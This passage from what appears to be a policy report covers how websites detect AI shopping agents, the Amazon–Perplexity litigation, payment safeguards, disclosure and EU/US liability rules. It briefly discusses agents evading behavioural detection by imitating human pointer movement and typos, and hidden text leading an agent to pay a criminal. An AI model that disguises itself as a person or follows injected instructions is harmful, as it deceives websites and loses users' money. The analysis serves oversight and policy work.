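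The agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked instead of moving across the page as a student's did. Several agents pasted their text, and Manus typed with an average gap of 1.4 milliseconds between keys. The researchers trained a classifier on these behaviors and on details of the browser and computer, such as screen size and installed fonts. The table gives its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both misses and false alarms.

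| Information available to the classifier | Tasks it had seen in training | A task it hadn't seen |
|---|---|---|
| Browser and computer details | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93–0.97 |

The right-hand column is a better guide to real websites, but even the 0.93 to 0.97 is probably too high, because the locally run agents used a few of the researchers' own computers and the classifier could partly learn to recognise those machines. Comet running on a florist's laptop would instead have that laptop's screen size and fonts.

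False alarms matter most while agents are rare. Suppose a shop gets a million visits a day, recognises 95% of agents and mistakes 1% of people for agents. If agents make 1% of the visits, the shop flags 9,500 agents and 9,900 people. If they make 10%, it flags 95,000 agents and 9,000 people. Some of the people flagged might be disabled users who navigate with a keyboard or assistive software, so blocking visitors on this evidence alone would be unfair and bad for business.

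As agents spread, the flags become more reliable, but developers also have more reason to make their agents imitate people. The seven agents all seemed to do little to avoid detection. An agent that moves the pointer in a curve and makes typing mistakes would be harder to catch, and the researchers expect an arms race.

#### Why would an agent identify itself?

Agents can instead identify themselves to websites. With Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key and the website checks the signature. The signature is hard to fake, but signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list Atlas and Comet among the agents that did not sign. When they turned on the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, the controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself.

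Few AI agents identified themselves to websites at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of 30 agents published stable identifying details for websites to check, while 6 presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, so its developer gives up access and gets little in return. Websites could change that by offering identified agents benefits such as faster checkout or higher spending limits.

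### Amazon against Perplexity, and then Muse

The most important dispute over this question is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose AI browser, Comet, was shopping in customers' Amazon accounts at their request without identifying itself as an agent. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's assistant, Comet, takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Only the user's machine communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win under federal or Californian anti-hacking law, because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the site.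 Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) adds that the judges regarded the assistant as a tool and not a person.

On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity could continue, but the case wasn't over. The judges had assessed only whether Amazon was likely to succeed under the anti-hacking laws, and left open claims based on Amazon's terms of service.

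*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then turned to those terms in an amended complaint filed on 21 September. In the complaint, Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

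Muse may be in a weaker legal position than Comet because it runs on a virtual machine that Meta provides. The judges said that an agent whose company communicates directly with a website might be treated differently. If courts follow that distinction, websites will find it easier to use anti-hacking law to keep out a hosted agent than one on the user's own computer, even though the hosted agent is usually safer for a non-expert.

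A shop's right to refuse agents can serve its commercial interests as well as safety. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so blocking Muse also protects it from a competitor. How much customers benefit depends on whether Amazon blocks the agents that make dangerous mistakes or any agent it doesn't own.

### What can banks and payment networks see?

A bank can see the amount, the recipient and the customer's past spending, but not what the customer asked the agent to do. It can still limit losses if the agent has a separate card number with its own weekly limit. The bank can then cancel that number without stopping the customer's ordinary card. A separate number costs very little per user and also works for a self-hosted agent, provided its owner doesn't give it the ordinary card instead.

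Total losses can be large even when each agent has a spending limit. If 35 million agents could each spend $50 a week, a fault or fraud that affected all of them could cost up to $1.75 billion in a week before anyone intervened. A payment network is better placed than any one agent provider to notice this, because it handles payments from every provider's agents. It could then delay the suspicious payments.

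Card networks can oversee agents' payments only if those payments carry a label. Otherwise, the networks have to guess which purchases agents made. Cryptocurrency transfers bypass banks altogether, and one agent with no transfer limit mistakenly sent $441,000 from its wallet.

### What do developers disclose about safety?

Outsiders can compare agents only if developers publish what they have tested. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of their 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no published internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. Only four had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

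Comet stands out because it combined the highest level of autonomy in the index with very little safety information. The researchers found no safety evaluation specific to Comet, no outside testing and no documented isolation. Users couldn't easily steer Comet once a task had begun. Perplexity had published research on resisting prompt injection, but no evaluation of how well Comet resisted it.

A missing document doesn't prove that a company skipped the test. The researchers used public information and didn't test the agents. Only 4 of the 30 developers sent substantive comments when asked. The index also stops at the end of 2025, before dots and Muse appeared, so it is better evidence of the industry's practices than of the products people now use.

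Publishing test results costs about the same whether an agent has a thousand users or 50 million, so mandatory disclosure would cost the largest providers the least per user. Few ordinary users would read the results, but journalists, insurers and app stores might, and they could turn them into something as simple as a rating.

### The EU's exemption for personal use

The European Union's AI Act places duties on "providers", who develop AI systems, and "deployers", who use them. Article 2(10) exempts individuals from the deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. The retired teacher whose agent negotiates an internet bill therefore has no duties under the Act, but a florist who uses the same agent to answer customers is a deployer.

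The exemption doesn't cover the provider. Under Article 50, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This protects the employee at the internet company who receives the agent's message. Separately, companies that supply general-purpose models must document them, and those with the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

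Most household tasks fall outside the Act's "high-risk" category, which has the strictest rules. But the category includes recruitment, so a florist who asks a general agent to rank job applicants could take on much heavier duties without realising it. The Act largely exempts free and open-source systems, but not from Article 50 or the high-risk rules, so OpenClaw's developers must in principle help people recognise its messages as AI. However, an owner who edits the software can remove the notice, and no regulator is likely to find out.

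### Who pays for an unwanted purchase?

If an agent books a non-refundable $600 dinner that its user didn't want, a user in the United States would probably bear the loss. For debit cards and bank transfers, Regulation E limits a consumer's liability when someone else makes a payment without authority. But consumers who give their card or login to someone who then exceeds their instructions remain liable until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make payments.

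The drafters had relatives and co-workers in mind. If courts treat an agent like a relative, the user gave it authority. If they treat it as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under a different law, the user made the payment. Either way, the user is responsible for the payment. Credit cards have a $50 limit on liability for unauthorised use, but that test also depends on whether the user gave authority, so the result is likely to be similar.

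In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, though a payer who was grossly negligent can lose the whole amount. For many online payments, the bank must also have the payer confirm the amount and the recipient. Someone who confirms the $600 dinner on their phone has authorised it, even if they only glanced at the details.

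| What happened | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses stolen card details | The bank bears most or all of the loss if the user reports it promptly | The bank bears all but €50 at most, unless the user was grossly negligent |
| The agent misunderstands and buys the wrong thing | Probably the user | The user, if they confirmed the payment. Otherwise the user has a better claim |
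| Hidden text makes the agent pay a criminal | Unsettled | Unsettled, but the user has a better claim if the bank skipped its usual check |

The entries for agents are inferences from rules that predate agents, and a court could decide differently. Visa's promise to consider the consumer's intent may matter more than the law at first, because few people will sue over the price of a dinner.

EU consumers can also return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, but this right doesn't cover restaurant and hotel bookings for a particular date. American law has no general equivalent for online shopping.

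New EU product liability rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. They cover software and count the destruction of personal data as damage, so the maker of a defective agent that deletes 15 years of family photographs could owe compensation. They don't cover purely financial losses or free software developed outside a business. The owner of a self-hosted agent may therefore have nobody to claim from.

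Making providers pay for some of these mistakes would give them a reason to set careful defaults, and they could spread the cost over all their users. But it could also lead them to refuse useful tasks or raise prices. A limited guarantee for purchases the user never confirmed would be a reasonable start, because the provider controls whether the agent asks for confirmation.

### Do state laws on frontier AI cover household agents?

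Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect in January 2027. These laws apply to some companies that make consumer agents, but they aren't designed to address household accidents.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A faulty update that cost a million people $300 each would fall well short of that, and a deleted inbox or an unwanted contract would fall much further short. The laws don't give users a refund or require an agent to ask before it spends money. They might help indirectly, since a company that watches its models for dangerous behaviour may also find less serious faults.

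Governments can also monitor agents without waiting for companies to report. Stein tracked downloads of public agent tools and found that the share of use involving tools that change something, such as sending an email or moving money, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. As part of the project, a trial with the UK's financial authorities tracked payment tools. The method can give early warning, since an unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared in the data months before Anthropic and OpenAI offered one to their customers.

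It also covers tools that self-hosted agents use, which most other measures miss. The cost hardly depends on the number of users. But a download doesn't show that anyone used the tool, and 90% of downloads were for software work, so a regulator would learn little from this data about what dots or Muse do for ordinary households.

### Which measures still work at 50% adoption?

The table uses shares of the roughly 270 million American adults and keeps the assumption of five tasks a week. The judgments about 50% adoption are estimates. The entry for recognising agents is based on the assumption that agents' share of website visits equals their adoption share.

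| Measure and who carries it out | 1% adoption | 10% adoption | 50% adoption | Cost per user as adoption grows | Self-hosted agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review flagged tasks (provider) | About 60 reviewers | About 640 | About 3,200, or 32,000 at 50 tasks a week. Stops working as a main safeguard | Flat, but rises with tasks per user | Cannot reach |
| Software looks for repeated faults (provider) | Misses rare faults | Works | Works best | Cheaper | Cannot reach, except partly through the model's supplier |
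| Narrow default permissions (provider) | Works | Works | Works unless complaints lead providers to loosen them | Cheaper | Only if the owner keeps them |
| Isolated machines (provider) | Works | Works | Works, but not for connected accounts | Flat | Only if the owner sets one up |
| Forced updates (provider) | Works | Works | Works if a few users get them first | Cheaper | Cannot reach |
| Complete remote shutdown (provider) | Works | Disruptive | Stops working as a routine measure, because too many people depend on the agent | Cheaper to run, but the disruption grows | Cannot reach |
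| Checking skills by hand (skill store) | Works with enough staff | Strained | Stops working if AI-written skills keep multiplying | Cheaper only if users grow faster than skills | Only skills from that store |
| File permissions and closed ports (operating systems, hosting companies) | Works | Works | Works | Cheaper | Reaches most |
| Recognising agents by behaviour (websites) | About half of those flagged are people | About nine in ten flagged are agents | Stops working if agents imitate people | Cheaper | Reaches |
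| Signed identifiers (providers, websites) | Few websites use them | Works for large providers | Works if identified agents get better access | Cheaper | Only if the owner opts in |
| Spending limits (banks, payment networks) | Works | Works | Works, but needs a limit on total losses too | Cheaper | Reaches card payments, not cryptocurrency |
| Published safety tests (developers, under legal duties) | Useful to experts | Useful for ratings | Useful for ratings and insurance | Cheaper | Rarely reaches volunteer projects |
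| Refund and liability rules (governments, banks) | Banks decide case by case | Disputes become common | Stops working without clear rules for agents | Roughly flat | Reaches payments, but there may be no provider to sue |
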